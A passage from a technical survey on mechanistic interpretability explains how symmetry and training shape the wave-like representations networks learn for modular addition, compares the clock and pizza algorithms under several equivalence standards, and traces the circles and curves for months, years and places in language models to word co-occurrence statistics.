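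A frequency that starts with a slightly larger amplitude than the others increases its lead. Suppose the phases are aligned and a neuron has only two frequencies, with amplitudes 0.8 and 0.6 in all three lists. Each amplitude's relative growth rate is the amplitude itself minus a common term that keeps the total size fixed. That term is 0.8³ + 0.6³ = 0.728, so the larger amplitude grows at a relative rate of 0.072 while the smaller one shrinks at 0.128. The gap widens until only one frequency is left. A neuron from the lookup network is the extreme case in which all the frequencies have equal amplitudes, and even the slightest difference between them would grow.

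Symmetry can't determine which frequencies a network learns because, with a prime modulus, relabelling the numbers by multiplication can turn any frequency into any other. If we relabel a network's starting weights this way and train it on the full table, we get a relabelled copy of the original result, with each frequency k replaced by another. So every frequency is equally likely to appear, provided that the distribution of starting weights and the optimizer both treat all the numbers alike. This argument works for any architecture that receives one-hot inputs, including transformers. The random starting weights determine which frequencies appear.

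He et al. prove that, in the networks they study, when the group is commutative and of odd size, the irreps that neurons settle on are uniformly distributed, and so are their phases. They also prove that if the phases start out aligned, the irrep with the largest starting amplitude comes to dominate, and its lead grows exponentially. Otherwise, an irrep with a large starting amplitude but badly aligned phases may not dominate.

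For other groups, the amplitudes become matrices. The theorem still leaves each neuron with one irrep, and the three matrices that describe its weights all have rank one, with the output matrix proportional to the product of the two input matrices. The proof finds every point at which training could stop and shows that training from random weights almost never ends at a point without this structure. It applies to the simplified loss, and training on the real loss follows the same path closely only for a limited time. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the finished network multiplies correctly. He and colleagues prove that it does for commutative groups of odd size, and rely on experiments for the rest.

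### What invariance forces without training

Marchetti and colleagues' proof doesn't use a loss function. Take a neuron that receives n numbers, one for each position on a cycle, and whose output stays the same when all the numbers move round by one place. Moving the inputs has the same effect as moving the weights in the opposite direction, so the moved weights must compute the same function as the original ones. The theorem assumes that two lists of weights of equal length compute the same function only if one is the other multiplied by a complex number z of size 1. This holds, for example, for a neuron that outputs the squared size of a weighted sum. Each move then multiplies the weights by z, and n moves return them to where they started, so zⁿ = 1 and z must be a turn by a multiple of 360°/n. The weights therefore go round a circle at a single frequency.

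For a noncommutative group, a matrix replaces z, and the same reasoning shows that these matrices form a representation. This representation is irreducible if the weights span the whole space of matrices. To show that a network contains every irreducible representation, Marchetti and colleagues also need the weights of different neurons to be orthogonal.

Yet the lookup network is invariant and has no waves, so it must violate one of the theorem's assumptions. When its inputs are moved, each neuron takes over the role of another instead of having its own weights multiplied by a factor. For ordinary deep networks, Marchetti and colleagues rule out such exchanges by requiring the neurons to be orthogonal and to differ in how strongly they affect the output when the input is close to zero. Invariance forces waves only when the architecture prevents neurons from exchanging roles. The theorem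 also assumes complex weights, while the networks in dispute have real ones, and it is unclear whether the theorem applies to attention.

The group's whole multiplication table can still be recovered from a network's weights even if the network is only nearly invariant and the weights are only nearly orthogonal. Marchetti and colleagues tested this on C₆, S₃ and a commutative group with eight elements. With random noise added to the training data, they still recovered the table in most of their 20 runs until the noise reached a standard deviation of about 0.5. But their loss rewarded both invariance and orthogonality directly, so these experiments don't show that ordinary training would produce either.

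### What remains free once the features are irreps

**Which irreps appear, and how many.** A network with the largest possible margin uses every frequency. It gives all the wrong answers the same score, because raising any one of them above the others would reduce the margin. Scores that peak at one answer and are equal everywhere else contain all frequencies in equal strength, so a few frequencies cannot produce them. Yet the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied relied on five frequencies out of 56. Its scores for the wrong answers were unequal, which doesn't affect accuracy as long as the right answer scores highest.

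The gap is even clearer for S₅. The theorem of Morwani and colleagues requires 1,190 neurons for this group. They trained a network with 2,000 neurons and found every irrep except the trivial one, with more neurons devoted to irreps of higher dimension. By contrast, most of Chughtai and colleagues' networks, with 128 ReLU neurons, used only two irreps. A paper by He and colleagues also reports a preference for higher dimensions, in a wide network trained on S₄, and attributes it to the starting weights, in which irreps of higher dimension tend to have a larger share. Wu and colleagues' calculation with ρ-sets suggests that in small networks, the number of neurons a complete circuit needs matters more. Both explanations may be right for the networks they describe, but the group alone cannot explain either preference.

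The margin theorem fixes the total strength of each frequency, because all wrong answers must receive the same score. Symmetry makes the frequencies equally strong only on average over many training runs. In a single trained network, the circles for some frequencies are usually larger than those for others.

**The phases of the two inputs.** The theorems fix the output phase as the sum of the input phases, but they don't fix the difference between α and β for any one neuron. When He and colleagues give both inputs the same embedding, the difference is zero in every neuron. The scores then have false peaks, half as high as the true one, at a + a and b + b. For 4 + 7 mod 13, the right answer 11 scores 2 while 8 and 1 each score 1, apart from a constant. These peaks are the pizza's dependence on a − b in another form, since

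cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c)) = ½ cos(w(2a − c)) + ½ cos(w(2b − c)).

If α and β are independent, the false peaks cancel. They must also cancel in a network with the largest margin, so the margin theorem rules out networks in which α = β in every neuron. This is consistent with the results of Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, who found a torus in networks that place the input embeddings side by side and a disc in networks that add them. The margin theorem applies only to the side-by-side networks, in which each input has its own weights.

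**How frequencies are distributed across neurons.** Each neuron uses exactly one frequency only with the squaring activation and the unusual penalty. When Morwani and colleagues used ReLU and ordinary weight decay, the main frequency made up about 90% of a typical neuron's input weights, measured by squared amplitude. The number of neurons per frequency also varies. Neurons settle on frequencies independently while the scores are small, but a shared embedding favors reusing the same frequencies. This might be why adding a trainable embedding sharply reduces the number of frequencies, which McCracken and colleagues observed but could not explain.

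### Changing the training objective

Apart from the invariance argument, these theoretical results concern networks that have to name the right answer. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) kept the environment the same and changed what the network learned to output. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Their networks learned to reach a goal in a maze with six two-way choices along the route. Different branches of the maze are equivalent because swapping them, along with the matching actions, leaves all the moves and rewards unchanged.

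Halvagal and colleagues trained one network with DQN, which predicts the future reward of each action, and another with PPO, which adjusts the probabilities of the actions directly. The networks had the same layers up to the output, received the same images and both solved the maze. With DQN, equivalent positions had similar activations, and positions that merely shared a best action did not. PPO produced the opposite pattern. The two methods also collect their training data differently, so the researchers added SARSA, which gathers data as PPO does but predicts rewards as DQN does. On a smaller maze, the SARSA network's activations followed the DQN pattern. The objective therefore seems to matter more than the data collection.

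This is good evidence that the symmetry of an environment doesn't determine which inputs a network represents similarly. But PPO's network may still encode the symmetry in a way the experiment missed, because the experiment measured only similarity, which detects invariance but can miss equivariance. Equivalent positions have the same expected reward, but the best action differs in 38% of equivalent pairs. The network's activations for one position might be a fixed rotation of those for its counterpart, and the two could still look dissimilar. Fitting one matrix to map between the activations in many such pairs, and testing it on the remaining pairs, would detect this.

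It is also unclear whether DQN's network learned the symmetry itself, because equivalent positions in this maze are the same distance from the goal, and Halvagal and colleagues acknowledge that a position's value coincides with the symmetry. The best action does not fully explain PPO's result either. Equivalent positions share a best action in 62% of pairs, compared with 30% of all pairs, so a network organized purely by action should represent equivalent positions as more alike than average, but Halvagal and colleagues report low similarity for them.

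### Separating symmetry from training

Symmetry alone determines very little. It fixes the list of irreps, and it guarantees that frequencies which relabelling can exchange are equally likely to appear if the starting weights and optimizer are neutral between them. It doesn't imply that a network will use irreps, as the lookup network shows. Symmetry does imply that each neuron has a single irrep when it is combined with a particular activation and either a limit on the size of the weights or a start from small scores. For all the irreps to appear, the network also needs enough neurons. None of the four results proves that a ReLU transformer with ordinary weight decay, trained on part of the table, will form circles, although such transformers often do.

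To test how much training determines the representation, an experiment could start from the lookup network instead of random weights. For addition mod 13, this network needs only 338 neurons. The task and its symmetry would be the same as in the usual experiment, but the network would already be correct. If we scale its weights down until all the scores are near zero and disturb them slightly, the analysis by He and colleagues predicts that the neurons will drift to single frequencies. If we scale the weights up until the loss is almost zero, the gradient nearly vanishes, and the network should remain a lookup table. Adding weight decay might then change it, because waves can achieve the same lead with smaller weights. If the scaled-up network turned into waves without weight decay, symmetry would determine more than the present theorems can explain.

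## When two networks count as running the same algorithm

Whether a task's symmetry determines the algorithm depends on what counts as a different algorithm. The lookup network, the clock and the pizza all add correctly, so they are the same if we compare only their answers, but almost any two networks are different if we compare their weights. Researchers use several standards between these extremes, and the clock and the pizza count as the same algorithm under some of them but not others.

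### Equal answers and equal information

Model stitching tests more than whether two networks give the same answers. Researchers train a map from one network's activations to another's, feed the result into the second network's remaining layers, and measure how well the combined network performs. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, explain this test in terms of information. They call two representations functionally similar if each contains all the information the other has about the correct answer, and representationally similar if each contains all the information the other has about the input. Representational similarity guarantees functional similarity on every task in which the input determines the answer, but the reverse is not true.

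The disc and the torus, for example, are functionally similar but not representationally similar. With an odd prime modulus, a point on the disc is the sum of two points on a circle, which is enough to work out the two numbers but not their order. Only the torus preserves the order, which doesn't matter for addition.

This standard is too loose if the map between representations can be arbitrarily complicated. The two input numbers determine their sum, so the inputs would count as functionally similar to the answer. Almudévar and Ortega therefore define similarity relative to a permitted class of maps. Two representations can then be different under linear maps and the same under more flexible ones. Almudévar and Ortega also argue for testing both directions, which matters for the torus and the disc because a linear map works in only one direction.

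### Why similar shapes are weak evidence

Researchers often compare geometry using a similarity matrix, which contains the dot product of the activations for every pair of inputs. Rotating or reflecting the activation space does not change this matrix, which is usually desirable because the next layer's weights can compensate for a rotation. But *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows that a symmetry of the inputs can change the matrix without changing what the network can do.

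Their simplest example has four neurons that respond to directions on a circle. Each neuron has a preferred direction and outputs the ReLU of the cosine of the angle between that direction and the input. Code A's preferred directions are 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and code B's are the same directions rotated by 45°. Suppose we test both codes on the inputs 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°.

In code A, each input activates its own neuron with strength 1, so any two different inputs have similarity 0. In code B, each input activates two neurons with strength 0.71. Neighbouring inputs share one of these neurons, so their similarity is 0.5, while opposite inputs have similarity 0. We can turn these similarities into positions, as we did earlier for the numbers mod 4, and ignore the coordinate that all four inputs share. The inputs then lie at the corners of a tetrahedron in code A and at the corners of a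 square in code B.

The two codes store a direction equally well, although these shapes suggest that they do it differently. Since ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t, subtracting the outputs of opposite neurons gives the input's exact coordinates. In code B, the axes for these coordinates are turned by 45°. If the axes are turned by an angle φ between 0° and 90°, neighbouring inputs have similarity sin φ cos φ, so the similarity matrix depends on an angle that makes no difference to the task.

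To see why this happens, let h(x) be the activations for input x and let g be a symmetry of the inputs. Replacing h(x) with h(g⁻¹x) reassigns the same activations to different inputs. If the task and the measure of error respect the symmetry, a suitably transformed readout does exactly as well as before. The similarities stay the same for every pair of inputs only if some rotation or reflection O(g) of the activation space satisfies

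h(g⁻¹x) = O(g)h(x) for every x.

In the four-neuron example, a 90° turn satisfies this condition because it only permutes the neurons, but a 45° turn does not. In modular addition, the torus satisfies it for every pair of shifts, since each shift rotates one of the two circles. The pizza's disc does not, because shifting only one input changes how far the average lies from the centre.

Symmetric test inputs can also make different codes look the same. Suppose code C has the same preferred directions as code A, but each neuron outputs 1 when the input is within 10° of its preferred direction and 0 otherwise. On the four test inputs, codes A and C have identical activations and therefore identical similarity matrices. At 45°, code A activates two neurons equally and the direction can be recovered, while every neuron in code C outputs 0. The test inputs don't reveal this difference because they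 are all quarter turns of one another, so they test the same part of every neuron's response.

The effect of φ shrinks in wide layers. If the number of neurons n is a multiple of four and each neuron responds to half the circle, the similarity of inputs 90° apart varies by (2/n) tan(π/n), after scaling activations to equal length. This is 0.5 for four neurons, 0.10 for eight and 0.02 for sixteen. But the effect stays large if neurons respond to a narrower range, and training can reduce the effective number of neurons. In some of Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth's networks, 15 neurons merged into four directions during training, and in others a penalty on activity silenced all but four neurons.

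They also trained 1,000 autoencoders, networks that learn to reconstruct their input, on 180 rotated copies of one handwritten character. Among the networks with 15 active neurons, the size of the network's offset angle correlated with the similarity between two images 25° apart (0.76) but hardly at all with reconstruction error (0.03). Centered kernel alignment, a common measure of similarity between matrices, fell steeply as the difference between two networks' offsets grew (correlation −0.91).

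Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth don't offer a general remedy. A measure has to be designed for a specific symmetry in order to ignore it, and the proposals they discuss require complete knowledge of how the inputs are distributed. For modular addition, we know the group, so we could try every pair of shifts and keep the best match. We can't do this for a language model whose symmetries nobody has listed.

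### Matching variables under intervention

Causal abstraction compares a network with an algorithm by changing both and checking whether they respond alike. The algorithm is a graph of variables, each computed from earlier ones, and an alignment map assigns parts of the network's activations to these variables. In an interchange intervention, researchers run the network on one input but replace the part assigned to a variable with the value that part takes on another input. The network passes if its output matches the algorithm's output after the corresponding variable is replaced in the same way.

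For example, suppose a network is adding 4 + 7 mod 13 and we replace part of a layer with its activations for 2 + 3. If that part holds the first number, the answer should change from 11 to 2 + 7 = 9. If it holds the sum, the answer should become 5. Replacing the entire layer would also give 5, whatever the algorithm, so a convincing test has to replace only part of it.

This test can distinguish a torus from a disc. On a torus, each input has its own two coordinates, so we can replace the first input without changing the second. On a disc, both inputs contribute to the same two coordinates, so replacing both coordinates changes both inputs, and replacing only one gives a mixture.

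The result depends on which alignment maps we allow. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map is unrestricted, any network that solves a task can be aligned perfectly with any algorithm for that task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that every layer keeps different inputs distinct and can still produce every output, and that the network is large enough for the algorithm's variables. Roughly, if the activations still identify the input, a complicated enough map can compute the answer the algorithm requires and find activations that produce it.

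Their experiments show that such maps can be learned in practice. One task used sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, and the model had to name the recipient. Sutter and colleagues used flexible nonlinear maps to align an algorithm for this task perfectly with language models whose weights were still random. On a simpler task about whether pairs of vectors are equal, they reached over 80% on a random network. Both results are from held-out examples, so they don't just reflect memorized training data. However, one of the algorithms they tried on the simpler task stayed near 50% with every map, which they attribute to the limited capacity of their nonlinear map.

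Linear maps don't lead to this collapse, and on the recipient task they reached near-perfect alignment only in the fully trained model. But restricting the test to linear maps assumes that networks store variables linearly. Sutter and colleagues conclude that there is no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity. Anyone who claims that two networks share an algorithm should therefore specify which maps they allow.

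### Many explanations for one network

Comparing two networks would be easier if each had a single correct explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether this is the case in networks small enough to check exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR as "either input but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", so there is more than one algorithm to find.

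They searched in two ways. Starting from circuits, they ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. On average, there were 535.8 ways to read a circuit's neurons as logic gates consistently with their activations. Starting from algorithms, they took two candidates and looked for groups of neurons that matched the intermediate gates under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

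The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search from circuits and from 8 to 3,700 in the search from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match in the search from algorithms, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

These counts overstate how many algorithms a network could be running, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places in a network as two explanations. XOR also has only four input combinations, so it rules out few explanations. When the researchers trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. An explanation of addition mod 113 has to fit 12,769 input pairs, so it probably has fewer alternatives, although nobody could list them all.

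Larger networks have a similar problem. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied three small language models on two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country that has the Eiffel Tower. For each question, he selected 12 neurons and overwrote them with their activations from the first step alone, naming the country. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then ranked "France" above "Paris", or the equivalent. He then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to change the ranking.

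Those subsets may still carry out the same algorithm. Yavuz found that the neurons' effects roughly add up, so two subsets could each contribute enough to the same sum to change the answer. Modular addition has the same kind of redundancy, since a clock can get the right answer from different subsets of its frequencies. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows that when either of two parallel pathways is sufficient, a circuit containing only one of them passes the usual tests. Adding interventions on single components resolves this case. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists the step from finding a circuit to claiming it is the only one as a common gap in interpretability research.

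Méloux and colleagues leave open whether uniqueness matters. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that works. But the dispute over clocks and pizzas is about which explanation is correct, so settling it requires a standard for choosing between rival explanations or showing that they are equivalent.

### Comparing sets of implementations

Sun and Toneva (2026) propose such a standard in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They call a simplified causal description of a network an interpretation, and every network that fits the description an implementation of it. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations. They are approximately equivalent if every implementation of one is less than a chosen distance ε from some implementation of the other.

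Their procedure estimates whether two networks are equivalent without interpreting either of them.

1. Make variants of each network by changing components that don't affect its behaviour on the task, so that the variants should share its interpretation.
2. Measure the distance between two networks by how badly a linear map predicts each one's activations from the other's.
3. Check whether the first network is closer to its own variant or to the second network, then swap the roles and repeat.

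If the networks share an interpretation, a network's own variants should be closer only about half the time, which gives a score, called congruity, of 1. The score is 0 if a network's own variants are always closer or always further away.

Sun and Toneva first tested this on transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score also reflects how closely two algorithms are related. On the task of naming a recipient, congruity averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family of language models and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but 0.13 between the two. Earlier circuit analyses had found the same division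 between the families.

The procedure can't determine how finely to describe an algorithm, because that depends on how we make the variants. The clock and pizza algorithms are equivalent by construction if we allow changes that turn a clock into a pizza, but they are not if every variant must preserve the intermediate quantities. The symmetry of the inputs can also affect the procedure's linear measure of distance. Over the whole circle, the best linear map between codes A and B leaves about 15% of the variance unexplained.

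Sun and Toneva also prove limits on what geometry can show. Let D be the distance between two networks' representations, and let κ₁ and κ₂ be the greatest distances between two implementations of the same interpretation. Then

distance between interpretations ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + D + error terms.

A broad interpretation can be implemented in very different ways, so κ₁ and κ₂ are large and the limit is loose even when D is zero. Similar geometry is therefore better evidence for a shared detailed mechanism than for a shared abstract one. A second inequality shows that if D is large compared with the error terms, the interpretations must differ by at least a minimum amount. This minimum is smaller when slight changes to a circuit can greatly change its representation.

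### Where the verdict on clock and pizza changes

The table applies each standard to the exact clock and pizza formulas with an odd prime modulus. Under every standard, making the comparison finer changes whether the two formulas count as the same algorithm.

| Standard | Coarser comparison | Finer comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Same: the highest score is at a + b | Different: only the pizza's scores depend on a − b |
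| Geometry | Same: both embeddings are circles | Different: the combined inputs form a circle in the clock and a disc in the pizza |
| Interventions | Same: replacing the combined point with that of another pair gives the other pair's sum | Different: changing the length of the pizza's average weakens its scores, but the clock's point always has length 1 |
| Interpretive equivalence | Same, if every network whose scores are sums of waves peaking at a + b is an implementation | Different, if implementations must share the intermediate quantities |

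Trained networks are harder to classify as clocks or pizzas than the formulas are. The network that Zhong and colleagues released as a clock has a disc in its first layer, so that layer resembles a pizza's, but the network's scores are closer to a clock's.

The coarser description covers more networks. The abstract algorithm that McCracken and colleagues propose applies to both discs and tori, and it led them to predict how the number of frequencies grows with the modulus. Researchers also can't analyze every network in detail. If a small model and a large one are equivalent on a task, as Sun and Toneva found for Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters, analyzing the small one may be enough. And when several circuits fit the evidence equally well, as in the results on uniqueness, it is safer to claim only what they have in common.

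But the coarser description leaves out information needed to predict errors and the effects of ablations. It implies that the scores peak at the right answer, but not that a network using the pizza algorithm, when reduced to a single circle, fails on inputs that are nearly opposite each other on that circle.

Unusual inputs separate the two formulas even more clearly. On the twelve-hour dial, 8 and 6 sum to 2. Suppose the embedding for 6 is halved in length. The clock multiplies coordinates, so its result is half as long but still points to 2 o'clock. The pizza averages (−0.5, −0.87) and (−0.5, 0), which gives a direction of about 221°. Doubling this angle gives 82°, which is closest to 3 o'clock, so the pizza's answer is wrong. In a trained network, halving an embedding could also change the attention weights, so the formulas would be only a rough guide.

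Differences like these are a good reason to count the clock and the pizza as two algorithms, even if they belong to one family. Symmetry and training may together lead most small networks to that family, but the architecture and the starting weights still affect which member a network resembles. How much detail a description should keep depends on what we want to predict. Compact proofs can help check whether it keeps enough to account for a particular network's accuracy.

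## Where the circles and curves in language models come from

Language models place the months on a circle, historical years along a curve, and US states in an arrangement that resembles a map. They do so even though text lacks the exact symmetry of the tables from which other networks learn to add or multiply. Karkada and colleagues trace all three shapes to how often words occur near one another. They also test whether the result they prove for simple word-embedding models predicts the shapes in larger models.

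### From word counts to waves

Let P(i) be the frequency of word i in a text, and P(i, j) the frequency with which words i and j occur within 16 words of each other. If two words had nothing to do with each other, P(i, j) would equal P(i)P(j). Karkada and colleagues measure the departure from this with

M(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / ½(P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)).

If two months occur together three times as often as they would by chance, M is (3 − 1)/2 = 1. For unrelated words, M is 0.

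Word2vec, a standard method for learning word embeddings, in effect adjusts the vectors until their dot products match M as closely as the number of dimensions allows. The vectors that match best come from the eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues, by the same procedure that turned the similarities of the numbers mod 4 into positions.

Now suppose M depends only on the interval between two months, so that January and February are as closely associated as November and December. Then the 12 × 12 block of M for the months is circulant, and its eigenvectors are waves. If the embeddings have enough dimensions to reproduce M exactly, the months lie on circles of frequency 1, 2, 3 and so on.

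The sizes of the circles depend on how quickly the association fades. In Wikipedia it falls roughly exponentially with the interval. Let the year have length 2, so that opposite months are 1 apart, and let the association fall by a factor of e over a distance σ. Karkada and colleagues add up the contributions from every way round the cycle, because a mention of January near April may refer to the same year's January or the next one. For many evenly spaced points, the radius of the circle of frequency n is then proportional to

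aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + π²n²σ²)).

When σ = 1, or six months, the second circle's radius is √((1 + π²)/(1 + 4π²)) = 0.52 times the first's (0.54 for exactly twelve points), and the third's is 0.35 times the first's. The slowest wave therefore takes up the two largest principal components, so a two-dimensional plot of the months shows a circle. A third component adds a wave of frequency 2. Since cos 2t = cos² t − sin² t, each month's height above the plane of the circle is proportional to x² − y², so the months lie on a saddle. Researchers had already noticed this shape in language models and named it after the Pringle, a saddle-shaped crisp.

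### Months form a loop and years a curve

Years don't wrap round, so their block of M is not circulant even if its entries depend only on the interval between years. Karkada and colleagues solve this case too, for entries that decline exponentially with the interval. The components are still sines and cosines, but they don't complete a whole number of cycles. If the years run from −1 to 1 and σ = 1, the first component is sin(2.03x), about two-thirds of a cycle, and the second is cos(3.29x) minus a constant, slightly more than one cycle. The first rises over most of the range, while the second is high in the middle and low at both ends, so together they trace an arch. Later components have higher frequencies and add ripples to the arch.

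This also explains why a linear probe, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of activations, can recover dates from a model. The first component is close to a straight line and, with σ = 1, accounts for 95% of the variance in a year's position. Adding the third component raises this to 99%. Karkada and colleagues prove a more general limit for evenly spaced words, treating opposite ends as joined. With r components, the squared error of the best probe falls at least as fast as 1/r for a line and 1/√r for a map. When they fitted probes to word embeddings for the years 1900 to 2020, the training error fell at the predicted rate.

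So a successful probe is weak evidence that a model has built a map or a timeline, because word counts alone can supply much of either. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) shows this by repeating published analyses with static word embeddings in place of language-model activations. The static embeddings passed the controls that earlier studies used to rule out explanations based on word associations. Spelling also contributes to probe scores. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examines probes that Gurnee and Tegmark trained on the Llama-2 language models and finds that spelling accounts for half to two-thirds of the raw score for places in the world and in the US. The probes still captured 63% to 77% of what spelling left unexplained.

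Over the whole globe, longitude wraps around, so the theory suggests that models should represent it as a loop instead of a line. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) reports that longitude appears to have a nonlinear representation, although this could have other causes.

### How closely text follows the symmetry

Karkada and colleagues counted words in 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia. The exponential curve fits the months well except at interval zero, where a month occurs near itself. This exception matters little because raising every diagonal entry by the same amount raises every eigenvalue by that amount and leaves the eigenvectors unchanged.

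Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, measured the fit on a smaller Wikipedia sample of 17 million words. They replaced the value of M for each pair of months with the average over all pairs the same number of months apart, and these averages explained 87% of the variance. The other 13% is noise or a real break in the symmetry. Even so, the months' positions on the first two circles matched the prediction with an average cosine similarity of 0.96. The comparison lets each predicted circle rotate to fit, which improves the match somewhat for any arrangement, but shuffling the month names reduced the similarity to 0.35.

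The theory also fits Gemma 2 2B, Google's two-billion-parameter language model, fairly well. Its activations form the predicted loop for months and the predicted curve for years. For the 48 contiguous states, Karkada and colleagues compared the main components with a model in which association depends only on distance. In both, the components vary slowly across the map, but they compared them only by eye. They also left out Gemma's largest component for the states, because it mostly separated two-token names, such as New York, from the rest. (Tokens are the pieces into which a model divides text.) Gemma processes years digit by digit, which makes 1735 and 1835 look more alike than their distance in time would suggest. Symmetry in the text is therefore only one influence on these activations, and not always the largest.

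### What a small break in the symmetry does

The four seasons show why a circle can persist when the statistics are imperfect. We give them the same similarities as the numbers mod 4: 2 for a season with itself, 1 for neighbours and 0 for opposites. A sine and a cosine share the eigenvalue 2, so the seasons lie on a circle. The alternating wave (1, −1, 1, −1) has eigenvalue 0.

Now suppose winter and spring occur together slightly more often, which raises their similarity from 1 to 1.2. After centring, the shared eigenvalue splits into 2.10 and 1.90. The radius depends on the square root of the eigenvalue, so the circle becomes an ellipse whose short axis is 95% of its long one. The plane of the ellipse also tilts by about 3° towards the alternating wave, but the seasons stay in order.

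The tilt depends on the gap between the circle's eigenvalue and the next one. Here the break mixes the two waves with strength 0.1 across a gap of 2, which gives a tilt of about 0.05 radians. If we lower the similarity of neighbours, the circle keeps its eigenvalue of 2 but the gap narrows, and the same break causes a much larger tilt.

| Similarity of neighbours | Circle's eigenvalue | Alternating wave's eigenvalue | Tilt after adding 0.2 to one pair |
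|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 3° |
| 0.1 | 2 | 1.8 | 22.5° |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 45° |

In the last row, the two largest components put winter and spring on the same point, so no circle is left. This happens however small the break is, because no gap separates the plane's eigenvalues from the others. In general, Weyl's theorem limits the shift of each eigenvalue to the size of the break, and the Davis–Kahan theorem limits the tilt of the plane to roughly the size of the break divided by the gap.

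For the months with σ = 1, the gap around the first circle is about five times the gap around the second, so the first circle should be more stable. Storan and colleagues found that neighbouring months were a median of 31° apart on the first circle and 66° apart on the second, compared with theoretical values of 30° and 60°. The first circle is closer to the theory, as expected, but this is only one comparison.

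Some breaks in symmetry strongly affect only a few words. "May" is also a verb, so its embedding sits apart from those of the other months, and Karkada and colleagues leave it out when they compute the components. In Gemma, the distortion largely disappears when the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month. The curve for historical years has kinks at the two world wars because so many articles discuss those years.

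Other breaks in the symmetry affect the whole scale. If the symmetry held exactly for years, a step of one year would have the same length everywhere on the curve. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, tested this for the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The years lay along the curve in almost perfect order, but later years were further apart. Distances along the curve fitted a scale of log(2019 − year), with a correlation of 0.99. On that scale, the stretch from 1989 to 1999 is 4.6 times as long as the stretch from 1900 to 1910.

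The symmetry may hold for this logarithmic time instead of calendar time. GPT-2 came out in 2019, so the scale measures how long ago each year was. But Modell and colleagues tried this scale only after equal spacing had failed, and a fair test would be whether it shifts in models released later. Equal spacing did work for the 365 dates of the year. In a text-embedding model from OpenAI, distances between the dates fitted an ordinary circle with a correlation of 0.97.

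### Why the circle survives without the months' own counts

Karkada and colleagues also tried a much larger break. They describe it as removing every sentence in which two months occur together. In the calculation, they set the count for every pair of months to the value expected by chance, which makes the whole 12 × 12 block of M zero. They then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products closely matched the deleted associations.

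The months' own block of M therefore can't be the whole explanation. Karkada and colleagues point to all the other words that vary with the season. "Ski" occurs near "December" more often than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. They describe this with a latent variable, a quantity that never appears in the data but influences it. Here it is the time of year t. Each word i has a favourite season tᵢ, and its frequency at time t is

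P(i | t) = P(i)(1 + g(t − tᵢ)),

where g is positive near zero and negative half a year away. If words occur independently once the season is fixed, averaging over the year gives

P(i, j) = P(i)P(j)(1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)),

where K(Δ) is the average of g(u)g(u + Δ) over the year. The association between two words now depends only on the interval between their seasons, so the symmetry follows from a shared cause and no longer has to be assumed.

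For example, suppose g is a cosine wave of height 0.5. Two words with the same season occur together 12.5% more often than chance, and two words with opposite seasons 12.5% less often. With 1,000 such words spread evenly over the year, the yearly wave has an eigenvalue of about 62.5. The block for the twelve months by itself has an eigenvalue of only 0.75. Setting that block to zero shrinks the months' circle by only about 1.2%, because the months keep their associations with the other 988 words.

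Karkada and colleagues checked this by keeping the months' block at zero and using only the months and a few helper words. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to put the months in order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. They chose the seasonal words by how well each lined up with the months, so that result is less surprising. The test with the full vocabulary is better evidence because it involved no such choice.

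### Other symmetries and other frequencies

Storan and colleagues extend the theory to other groups. Suppose a group's elements can be matched one to one with a set of words, and M stays the same when the group permutes the words. Then the words' coordinates are entries of the matrices of the group's irreps. For a cycle, these coordinates give the same circles as before.

They tested a noncommutative case on the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. Transposition moves every chord up by the same number of semitones, and inversion exchanges major and minor chords. Averaging M over transpositions explained 83.0% of its variance with 26 separate values. Averaging over inversions as well reduced this to 19 values and still explained 82.2%. The predicted positions of the chords matched those in the embeddings with a cosine similarity of 0.98. The prediction takes its constants from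 the same counts, so this match is better evidence for the kind of shape than for the ability to predict positions in advance.

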